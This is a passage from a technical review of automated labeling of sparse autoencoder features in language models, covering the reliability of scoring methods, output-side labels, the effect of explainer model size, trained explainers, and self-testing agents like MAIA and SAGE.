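Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they made, and advise against using it on its own. Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed with people better than any other score. The first finding concerns reliability, which is whether repeating a measure gives the same result, and the second concerns validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. Counting the letters in a label, for example, would be perfectly reliable but would not show whether the label was right. Van der Ben and colleagues state that they tested only reliability.

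The two properties are still connected, because noise limits how well a score can agree with any other measure. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with another measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues found an ICC of 0.35 for fuzzing across draws on Pythia, which would limit the correlation to 0.59. On Apertus, the limit would be 0.40. Paulo and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.69, which requires a reliability of at least 0.48, so their version of fuzzing was probably more repeatable.

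The average scores may explain this. On Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues' mean fuzzing scores were between 0.53 and 0.57 in every condition, about what Paulo and colleagues got from an untrained dictionary. When almost every label scores near chance, the test has few real differences to detect, so its rankings will be mostly noise. Paulo and colleagues' median was 0.76, and the middle half of their scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86. They used a larger subject model, a different scorer and ten times as many passages for each feature, and no experiment has yet shown which of these matters most. The conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable applies to one small version of the test, and the evidence that it agrees well with people comes from a single study of 81 labels.

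Researchers who repeat their own version of a score on several draws can also check, alongside the ICC, whether the same features score highest each time. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest caution if the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. Averaging over draws can help when the ICC is low but positive. By the usual formula for averaged measurements, the ICC of the detection scores would rise from 0.18 to 0.5 with five draws on Pythia, and from 0.07 to 0.5 with 14 draws on Apertus. The ICC estimates for simulation and purity were below zero, so there is no evidence of stable differences between features that more draws would reveal.

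## Labels for what a feature makes the model say

Nearly all the scores described so far test whether a label predicts when a feature is active. A label can pass these tests without indicating what the feature does to the model. What activates a feature depends on the SAE's encoder, while its effect on the model depends on its direction, and the two can have different meanings. Input-side labels describe what activates a feature, and output-side labels describe what it makes the model say.

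Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature tends to be active where such a word is likely to come next, but the passages themselves have no simple description. For example, "The scandal badly damaged the bank's" and "Among violin makers she has an excellent" share no topic. To label the feature from text like this, an explainer has to work out what the subject model was about to predict. That gets harder as subject models become more capable, even though the pattern in the output can remain simple.

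Sometimes the text that activates a feature and the output it promotes are both easy to describe but differ in meaning. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Their blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes another feature that is active on events such as elections and inaugurations and promotes words like "day" and "year", as in "election year". Experiments with DAFI, a system that tests its own hypotheses about features, also suggest that input and output meanings often differ.

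### Three sources of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from vocabulary projection. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix, W, to get a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Vocabulary projection applies this step directly to a feature's direction d:

logits = W · norm(d)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its last step. Suppose the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the rows of W for "war", "bank" and "calm" are (2, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −2). Ignoring the rescaling, the three logits are 2.0, −0.2 and −2.2, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "calm". Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave an explainer the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens for each feature. The method needs no text, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output, which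 can change the feature's effect. Labels from projection predicted the output worse for features in early layers than for those in late ones.

A more direct method is to amplify the feature and see which tokens become more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 32 random passages through the model, fixed the feature's activation at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit. Paulo and colleagues instead used passages on which the feature is active. They cut each passage off at the first active token and gave the explainer the tokens whose probability rose most. In one solved example in their prompt, the intervention makes "one" more likely after "For some reason" and "4" more likely after "Given 4x is less than 10", and the answer is "numbers".

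The third source is the text that the model writes while the feature is amplified. This text can reveal a change of topic or tone that a list of single tokens would miss. It takes longer to produce, and researchers have mainly used it to test labels written from token lists or activating text.

Ordinary activating examples sometimes also contain a clue to what a feature makes the model say, if they include the words after the active token. The 2026 forum post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* discusses a feature that Anthropic researchers labeled "say a capital". The name of a capital always follows the token on which the feature is most active. This is only a correlation, but checking for it takes no extra work.

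### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues test an output-side label by asking whether the changed text makes the label easier to guess. For a label z, the intervention score is

S = average over prompts of [log p(z | y′) − log p(z | y)]

Here y is the subject model's normal continuation of a prompt, y′ is its continuation with the feature amplified, and p is the probability that the scorer gives to the label after reading the text. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.005 after the normal continuation and 0.02 after the amplified one, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.39. An irrelevant label should score about zero.

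The experiments used 30 prompts for each feature and continuations of up to eight tokens. Ten separate prompts supplied the evidence for writing the label. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, estimated the probability that a sentence saying the passage contained an "amplified amount of" something would end with the label.

Scores are comparable only if all the interventions are equally strong. A large enough push along almost any direction will make a model produce the same few tokens regardless of the prompt. A label that names those tokens would then score well, even if the feature has no clear effect at normal levels. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, p(t), and with it, p′(t):

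strength = average over prompts of Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t))

If an intervention turns an even choice between two tokens into a 90–10 split, the divergence is 0.51. The amplification of each feature was adjusted until the intervention's strength was within about 10% of a chosen target.

In layer 32, labels for real features scored higher than labels for a random SAE's features, and higher than real labels assigned to the wrong features. Scores were generally higher in later layers, which are closer to the output.

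Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose activating text was hard to describe were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. The fuzzing scores were for labels written from activating text, and the intervention scores were for labels written from changes in token probabilities, so the correlation doesn't show that a label that describes activating text well is bad at predicting outputs. The correlation was weaker in early layers, where almost all intervention scores were low, and in layer 41, for reasons Paulo and colleagues could not identify.

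### Combining input and output evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the same two tests on both kinds of label. They used 12,160 features and neurons from four models, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. The input-side labels came from the five sentences that activated each feature most.

For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. A label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the subject model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four levels of intervention on the feature, which gave 12 short texts. It did the same for two random features. A judge model then chose which of the three sets the label described, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

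The table shows the percentage of labels that passed. "Between layers" refers to SAEs for the activations that pass from one layer to the next, and "neuron layers" to SAEs for the output of a layer's neurons. For the column "All evidence", the team gave the explainer the data from all three methods at once. For the last column, the team joined the three separate labels.

| Features | Test | Activating text | Projection | Amplification | All evidence | Labels joined |
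|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, between layers | Input | 57 | 50 | 45 | 67 | 58 |
| | Output | 49 | 57 | 55 | 65 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, neuron layers | Input | 50 | 21 | 22 | 56 | 32 |
| | Output | 35 | 37 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, between layers | Input | 30 | 18 | 21 | 36 | 29 |
| | Output | 72 | 64 | 72 | 71 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | Input | 86 | 71 | 74 | 86 | 85 |
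| | Output | 37 | 46 | 44 | 42 | 45 |

Labels from activating text always did better on the input test than labels from the two output-side methods. They usually did worse on the output test, and for Gemma's neuron layers they barely beat guessing. The exception was Llama's features between layers, where they matched labels from amplification and beat labels from projection.

Combining the evidence helped most on Gemma, where it beat each method used alone on both the input and output tests. On Llama's neurons, it did no better than projection alone on the output test. Some of the gain on the input test may come from longer labels, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest give the model that writes the test sentences more chances to include an activating token. The test is also lenient, because any difference in average activation counts as a pass. Human ratings still support the main result.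 Six graduate students rated labels for 100 Gemma features, and the combined labels did best for both input and output.

The team also compared input-side labels, from activating text, with output-side labels, from projection, for 100 Gemma features, considering only labels that passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different but related aspects, such as events and time. For another 23%, the output-side label was a more general version of the input-side one, and for the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. An input-side label alone would therefore have left something out for more than half of these features.

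Output-side evidence can also help with features that have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens that the features promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features between layers, but only 9% of those in neuron layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token, so they don't show that these features matter in ordinary text.

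### What the weights show without any text

In *Beyond Activation Patterns*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried to characterize features using only the weights of the SAE and the subject model. They used vocabulary projection to find the tokens each feature promotes. They also compared the feature's encoder weights with the vectors that represent input tokens, to find the tokens most likely to activate it. They checked whether a feature's tokens formed a clear group, but didn't write labels.

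A feature counted as having a clear output meaning if it met three conditions:

- its ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings
- the model represented those tokens by similar vectors
- the feature's effect was concentrated on a few tokens

By this standard, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B had a clear output meaning. The shares depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of each measure in one layer. For both Gemma models, the share was about 50% with looser cutoffs and about 10% with stricter ones. The spelling condition favors features that promote variants of one word, such as "http" and "HTTPS". A feature that promotes "day", "month" and "year" could fail it even though its meaning is obvious.

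In Llama, almost no features in the early layers had a clear output meaning, but over 60% did in the final layer. Clear input meanings were common in the first layers and almost absent after about a third of the model. Gemma had more features with clear output meanings near both ends than in the middle.

Liu and Deng tested whether the promoted tokens reflected a real effect by setting features to zero on text where they were active. Removing a feature with a clear output meaning changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a feature of similar size without a clear output meaning changed the same token's logit by only 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison favors the features with clear output meanings, because the token was chosen to suit them, but they also had a much larger effect on the overall next-token probabilities.

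Features without a clear output meaning may still be important. Some influence attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights and found that removing them changed the next layer's attention far more than removing comparison features did. A list of promoted words would describe that role poorly.

### Faithfulness in FADE

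FADE's fourth measure, faithfulness, tests whether changing a feature can make the model write about the concept in its label. Puri and colleagues have the subject model continue random passages with the feature set to several different levels, and another model judges which continuations express the concept. The score is

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any level tested. Suppose the concept appears in 5% of continuations with the feature at zero, and in 4%, 10% and 24% at three other levels. Faithfulness is then (0.24 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.20. A score of 1 would mean that every continuation expressed the concept at one of the levels tested.

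Labels for Gemma features based on vocabulary projection had an average faithfulness of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for labels based on activating text. The vocabulary projection labels were worse on clarity (0.38 against 0.57), responsiveness and purity. Giving the explainer 50 activating examples instead of five left faithfulness at 0.17, which suggests that adding examples does little to improve a description of how a feature affects the model's output.

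Faithfulness uses whichever intervention strength works best, whereas intervention scoring holds the strength fixed. The highest of several shares will often exceed R₀ by chance alone. Puri and colleagues also didn't check whether the continuations remained fluent. A feature that suppresses a concept scores about zero even if its label is right, because the formula counts only increases.

### When an output-side label is worth the cost

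The choice between an input-side and an output-side label depends on what someone wants to do with the feature. In a blog post, Gur-Arieh's team describes a hypothetical feature that is active on dangerous requests and promotes refusal. Someone searching conversations for dangerous requests needs the input-side label, and can test it with detection and fuzzing. The output-side label is needed for steering, which means changing a feature to control the model, in this case to make it refuse more often. Someone who relied on the input-side label for steering might expect more dangerous requests instead of more refusals.

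Claims that a feature causes a behavior also need output-side evidence. Causal tests of GPT-4's neuron labels have shown that a label can fit the text that activates a neuron without describing the neuron's effect on the model. Even a list of the tokens a feature promotes is only a prediction of its effect until someone tests it by intervening on the feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that producing this evidence through projection and amplification takes at least 100 times less computation than collecting activating text for all of Gemma 2 2B's neurons. It therefore makes sense to include the tokens each feature promotes in the explainer's prompt, especially for later layers, and to run the slower tests on continuations only for features that someone plans to steer or cite as a cause.

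## Whether stronger explainers write better labels

A more capable explainer might notice patterns in the evidence that a weaker one misses, and the earliest results suggested that it does. Puri and colleagues note that GPT-4 earned the highest scores of any explainer model in the 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons, although human contractors still wrote better labels. Later experiments on dictionary features found clear gains from replacing a very small explainer with a stronger one, but smaller and less certain gains from replacing a fairly large one.

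### Comparisons by model size

Paulo and colleagues compared labels from two Llama models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person. The table gives median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
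| Control: label of a random feature | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the explainer raised the fuzzing score by 0.06 and the detection score by 0.04. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude changed either score by at most 0.01. Paulo and colleagues concluded that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off, but they had not tuned their prompt for Claude, and Claude might have done better with a different prompt.

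The person labeled only 100 features. The scores are so spread out that the median for 100 features could easily shift by 0.02 by chance, so the fuzzing and detection scores can't be used to rank the person, Claude and Llama 70B. The fuzzing and detection figures for the smallest model, Llama 8B, as explainer are identical, down to the quartiles, to those the paper gives for it as scorer. If both rows come from one run in which Llama 8B both wrote and scored the labels, its lower scores are partly due to poor scoring.

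Puri and colleagues compared six explainers on randomly chosen features from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, using the four FADE measures. GPT-4o mini did all the scoring.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B, compressed | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
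| Purity | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Scores improved most between the two smallest models, partly because Llama-3.2-1B often failed to follow the required output format. From Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, clarity rose by 0.11, purity by 0.07 and responsiveness by 0.05. Puri and colleagues concluded that better models produce better labels.

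The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters came close to the best commercial model. GPT-4o led it by 0.07 on clarity and by 0.02 to 0.03 on responsiveness and purity. Some of the lead on clarity may come from the scoring, in which GPT-4o mini wrote new passages from each label. It may be better at following labels from itself or a closely related model. That would help explain why GPT-4o mini beat Llama 70B on clarity but only tied it on responsiveness and purity.

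Cheaper changes can improve labels as much as a stronger explainer does. In one study, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o raised clarity by 0.03. Showing the explainer 50 activating examples instead of 15 raised it by the same amount, and adding solved examples to a prompt that had none helped more.

### Why the scores level off

The plateau that Paulo and colleagues found has at least three possible causes. The labels may already be as good as short descriptions can be, the tests may not detect further improvement, or the examples in the prompt may not contain enough information for a stronger explainer to write better labels.

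The person's labels had a median simulation score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama 70B's. This is evidence that the models had not reached the limit of how good short labels can be, at least for some features. It is hard to tell how consistent the person's lead was, because the paper gives the middle half of Claude's simulation scores as 0.28 to 0.32, which is oddly narrow when the individual labels it discusses scored from 0.04 to 0.73.

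The same result suggests that fuzzing and detection miss some differences in label quality. The person's labels tied with Llama 70B's on both tests, even though they were more useful for simulation. Both tests used random inactive passages, so an explainer would gain almost nothing by writing "stop after a negative word" instead of "the word stop". Clarity does penalize broad labels, and GPT-4o's largest improvement over Llama-3.1-8B was on that measure.

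Simulation scores can also miss an improvement that people notice. When Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's original prompt, labels from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tied on simulation, but human raters clearly preferred GPT-4's.

Part of the problem may be that the scorer is too weak. Paulo and colleagues mostly used Llama 70B as the scorer, including for Claude's labels. Simulation scores rose when Claude did the scoring, so Llama 70B had not made full use of the information in the labels. If a stronger explainer draws finer distinctions, a weaker scorer may apply them wrongly, and then they won't raise the label's score.

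There is also good evidence that the examples limit what an explainer can do. In Puri and colleagues' comparison, faithfulness, which tests a feature's effect on the model's output, stayed between 0.15 and 0.19 for every explainer except the smallest. These explainers had seen only text that activates the feature. Vocabulary projection did better on this measure by simply listing a feature's ten most promoted words, with no language model writing the label at all. (The team ran this test only on labels with at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness, so the averages may cover different features.)

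An extreme case is a feature that responds to line breaks, from a Gemma dictionary with 65,000 features. Puri and colleagues had split their text into sentences and removed the line breaks, so the explainer received unrelated sentences and described mathematical expressions and significant numbers. No explainer could have worked out the right label from those sentences, though a more careful one might have answered "NO CONCEPT FOUND", which the prompt allowed. Neuronpedia's examples did include the line breaks, but its label, about function definitions in programming, was also wrong, so an explainer can still misinterpret suitable examples.

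Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much scores change when one explainer replaces another of similar strength. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, both small commercial models, received the same ten sequences for each feature, and Gemini Flash scored all the labels. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is high when features keep their scores after the explainer is replaced.

| Subject model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
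|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Detection scores depended little on which model wrote the label. Drawing new examples while keeping the same explainer disrupted detection, simulation and purity scores much more than switching explainers did. Fuzzing scores were unstable in both cases.

This fits the idea that the examples matter more than which of two similar models reads them. However, a new draw also changed the test passages, so some of the disruption had nothing to do with the labels. A fair comparison of explainers should give them the same examples and test their labels on the same passages. Otherwise, sampling noise could easily hide a difference of a few hundredths.

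Of the three explanations, these results make a ceiling on label quality the least likely. Insensitive tests and uninformative examples probably both contribute, but these experiments do not separate their effects. If the examples are the main limit, explainers should write better labels when they can gather more evidence themselves, as multi-step agents do.

### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Tests that use newly written text show larger differences between explainers. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared labels for dictionary features in two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. The researchers took labels from Neuronpedia written by GPT-4o mini (the site's default), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also trained their own explainer.

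Their main measure, generative accuracy, tests whether the feature activates on text that a language model writes from the label. They also used two tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The input test compares the feature's activations on sentences that should fit the label and sentences that should not. In the output test, a judge tries to pick out the text produced by amplifying the feature. The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over the six layers.

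| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia default) | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| He and colleagues' trained explainer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

Labels from GPT-5 and Claude were far better than the default labels at predicting what activates a feature. They scored only about three points higher on the output test, which is what we would expect if the explainers worked mainly from activating text. The two strong models were nearly equal overall, and neither always beat the default. On one layer of Gemma 2 27B, GPT-5 had a generative accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 37.6% for GPT-4o mini. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 features per layer, so a gap of two or three points on one layer could be due to chance.

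These results are good evidence that labels can improve beyond the level of Llama 70B or GPT-4o mini. They are weaker evidence of how much the explainer contributed, because the labels came through Neuronpedia and the prompts or examples may have differed too.

Puri and colleagues found that those differences can have a large effect. Labels that GPT-4o mini wrote using their prompt and examples scored 0.58 for clarity on a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, while Neuronpedia's existing labels scored 0.43. That 0.15 gap is larger than the one between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o in their comparison of explainers. However, they had used FADE to refine their prompt, which gives their labels some advantage on FADE's measures.

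GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how much the strongest models released since then would add. An experiment to measure this would give old and new explainers identical prompts and use tests that detect both broad and narrow labels.

### Training an explainer for the job

Another approach is to train a small model to write labels. The research lab Transluce did this for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It generated several labels for each neuron, kept those with the best simulation scores, and trained a copy of the same model to write similar labels. Puri and colleagues report that the resulting explainer outperformed GPT-4o mini.

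What such an explainer learns depends on the score used to select its training labels. Puri and colleagues found that its labels had slightly higher clarity than their own but much lower responsiveness and purity. For one neuron, its label described names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" and had a simulation score of 0.77. The neuron responded to similar names, but also to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in code, so the label's purity was close to zero. Puri and colleagues' label had higher purity and lower clarity, but it was also incomplete because it mentioned only the word "is".

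He and colleagues trained their explainers to work without text examples. Each one starts as the instruction-tuned version of the subject model and receives the feature's direction d directly. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the model's second layer the method adds the direction to the placeholder's activations h:

h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖d‖) d

The fraction scales the added vector to the length of h. The explainer first learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels from directions. It then writes several candidate labels for each feature in a new set. Another model writes texts that fit each candidate, and the subject model processes them. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.

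Further training uses pairs of better and worse labels, chosen by their scores. Suppose four candidate labels for a feature score 9, 8.5, 5 and 0, and the method requires the worse label to score at least 20% below the best. It pairs the 9 with the 5, because the 8.5 is too close and the 0 would be too easy to tell from the 9. Training then raises the explainer's probability of writing the better label relative to the worse one. He and colleagues ran two rounds of this training, and the improved explainer wrote the candidates for the second round.

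On features it had not seen in training, the explainer beat GPT-5 and Claude on generative accuracy in all six layers, and on the input and output tests in five layers each. The models He and colleagues trained had 8 to 27 billion parameters, so specialized training made up for a large gap in general capability.

The size of the advantage calls for some caution, because generative accuracy is close to what the training rewarded. The reward also counts only the highest activation, so the label "the word stop" could earn the full reward for a feature that responds to "don't stop" if just one of the texts happened to contain that phrase. A label that is too narrow could also earn the full reward, because the method doesn't measure how much of the feature's activity the label covers. Generative accuracy and the input test don't measure this either. The gain on the output test is more surprising,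 because training did not reward it directly. It may come from giving the explainer the feature's direction, which determines the feature's effect on the model.

### Similarity to the subject model

An explainer that takes a feature's direction as input may write better labels if it is similar to the subject model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several explainers on Neuronpedia's labels for features in Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted each feature's direction into the explainer's input and tested the explainers on 1,550 other features. GPT-4.1-mini rated from 0 to 100 how closely each new label matched Neuronpedia's, and a simulator measured how well the label predicted the feature's activations.

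| Source of label | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject model | 76.0 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained conversion | 63.9 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained conversion | 74.1 | 0.45 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.34 |
| Neuronpedia's own label | 100 | 0.43 |

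The two rows for Llama-3.1-70B differ in the starting values of the matrix that converts each direction to the larger model's size. The matrix is needed because the 70B model's activations at each layer are lists of 8,192 numbers, while those of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096. When the matrix started with random values, the 70B model did much worse than the 8B model. Li and colleagues then trained the matrix beforehand to turn the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's activations on the same text. With this preparation, the 70B model came within two points of the 8B model on the match with Neuronpedia and tied with it on simulation.

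Most of the 8B model's advantage on these features therefore came from reading directions in a form it already used. The experiment doesn't show that a larger model is worse at describing features from text. Nor does it show that the explainer has to be the subject model itself, since the closely related Llama-3-8B did equally well. Similarity to the subject model wasn't the only factor. With Gemma 2 9B as the subject model, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 on the match with Neuronpedia, compared with 43 for Gemma 2 9B itself and 34 for Llama-3.1-8B.

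Neuronpedia's labels are an imperfect standard, because an explainer can lose points for correcting a mistake in them. Li and colleagues examined 100 labels that the judge had scored at zero. They attributed about 44% of the failures to wrong or ambiguous labels on Neuronpedia and 11% to the judge. Another 18% involved features that were active too rarely to characterize easily, and the remaining 27% or so were errors by the explainer. For example, Neuronpedia labeled a feature that responded to phrases like "rather than" as being about computational terms, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

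The trained explainer's labels scored slightly higher on simulation than the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on. This can happen if the errors in the training labels are fairly random, because the explainer learns the regular relationship between directions and meanings without learning each mistake. However, the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so it may give higher scores to labels written in a similar style.

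### Small models behind public labels

Many public labels come from small, inexpensive models. GPT-4o mini wrote the default Neuronpedia labels in He and colleagues' comparison. The explainers built by He and colleagues and by Li and colleagues also first learned from labels on that site. A vague or wrong public label is poor evidence that a feature has no clear meaning, because a stronger explainer, or the same one with a better prompt, might find the pattern.

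For a first pass over a whole dictionary, a model about as capable as Llama 70B or GPT-4o mini is a reasonable choice, since much smaller models wrote clearly worse labels in the controlled comparisons. Someone who plans to rely on particular features should have a stronger model relabel them and test the old and new labels on the same fresh passages. These should include some passages that resemble the activating text but don't activate the feature.

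## Explainers that test their own hypotheses

An explainer that writes a label in one pass is limited to the examples in its prompt, but one that can run experiments can test the label on new text and correct it. OpenAI's 2023 method for revising labels was an early version of this, and newer systems repeat the process over many rounds.

### One feature through the loop

Each round has four steps:

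1. The explainer proposes one or more labels.
2. It writes texts that should activate the feature if a label is right, and often similar texts that should not.
3. The subject model and its dictionary process the texts, which gives the feature's real activations.
4. The explainer accepts, revises or drops each label, and starts again if necessary.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of the open model Qwen3-4B that a one-pass explainer had labeled as English negative contractions using "n't". If that label were right, "won't" and "don't" would activate the feature. The paper's agent tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and both gave zero activation. It finally labeled the feature much more narrowly, as the ending "'t" after "can". Line breaks and punctuation made little difference.

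Sometimes a test shows only that a label is wrong. He and colleagues generated texts from a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions, and none of those texts activated the feature. The label from their own explainer named the programming language Dart and some of its components, and texts generated from that label activated the feature strongly.

### MAIA, an agent for vision units

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the forerunner of these systems, which studies image networks. MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a model that handles both images and text, and a small library of programming tools. It writes Python programs that find the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's activation on them. For example, it tested one unit on images of a bow tie on a pet and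 on a child. MAIA can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has no access to the earlier experiments, to describe the images. This reduces the risk that expectations from those experiments bias the descriptions.

MAIA labeled 100 units in each of three networks. New images generated to fit its labels activated the units more strongly than images generated to fit MILAN's. In one network, the average activation was 3.50 for MAIA's labels, 2.99 for MILAN's, and 4.15 for those of human experts, who labeled a quarter of the units with the same tools as MAIA.

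The team also built 85 artificial units with known behavior, such as one that responds to dogs only when there is a leash. Human judges thought MAIA's description was more accurate than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and more accurate than the experts' in 53%. The group's earlier agents had failed to accurately describe almost half of the functions in a benchmark with known answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*.

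An outside test was less favorable to MAIA. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers mark which photographs fit each label, then estimated how well a photograph's fit to the label predicted the unit's activation across a whole dataset. The average correlation was 0.12 for MAIA, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.19 for a one-concept version of Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations. The testers' own group developed both of the higher-scoring methods, but it also developed another method that did no better than MAIA.

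Oikarinen and colleagues think that MAIA concentrates on the strongest activations, so its labels are too specific to cover weaker ones. That would explain why the tests disagree, since images generated from a label can't show what the label leaves out. MAIA might do better on sparse features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things.

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few tests. Gathering evidence does not remove this bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge other agents' work and can check the facts themselves. A single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of the models' correct verdicts. MAIA is still in use, and *AnyBottle* (2026) lets it run for 25 rounds before it must choose a label.

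### SAGE and the gain from testing

SAGE applies the loop to dictionary features, with GPT-5 in all four roles. The Explainer reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four labels, and the Designer writes texts to test them. The Analyzer and Reviewer then interpret the activations and accept, reject, or refine each label, or keep it for now and try a different text to find out why the prediction failed. If a feature responds to several unrelated patterns, SAGE can end with more than one label.

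Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same strongest examples, so a more capable explainer can't account for the gains. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a label that raise the feature's activation above half its maximum in those examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on other existing passages, where the feature's activations are high, medium and low. The table shows averages over the four layers.

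| Subject model | Generative, one pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose in all twelve layers, by 0.28 on average. Predictive accuracy rose in eleven layers and did not change in the other, and its average gain was only 0.07. SAGE accepts a label when its test texts activate the feature, and generative accuracy measures nearly the same thing. The gain in predictive accuracy is therefore the better guide to how much better the labels describe the features' behavior on ordinary text. The figures for single layers are weak evidence, because one feature going from complete failure to complete success would raise a layer's average by 0.1.

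### Counterexamples close to the label

An explainer that tests its own label can correct it only if the tests include cases where the label fails. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) observe that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to fail to account for polysemantic features. They test labels on inactive sentences that are similar to activating ones. They also split each label into components and refine it step by step in a branching search. Both changes improved the labels, and testing on similar inactive sentences also exposed biases in existing methods.

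Close counterexamples are especially important for abstract labels. A feature that seems to represent reasoning might respond only to words that often accompany reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting tokens into text and by using a language model to help find counterexamples.

### Three hypotheses per feature

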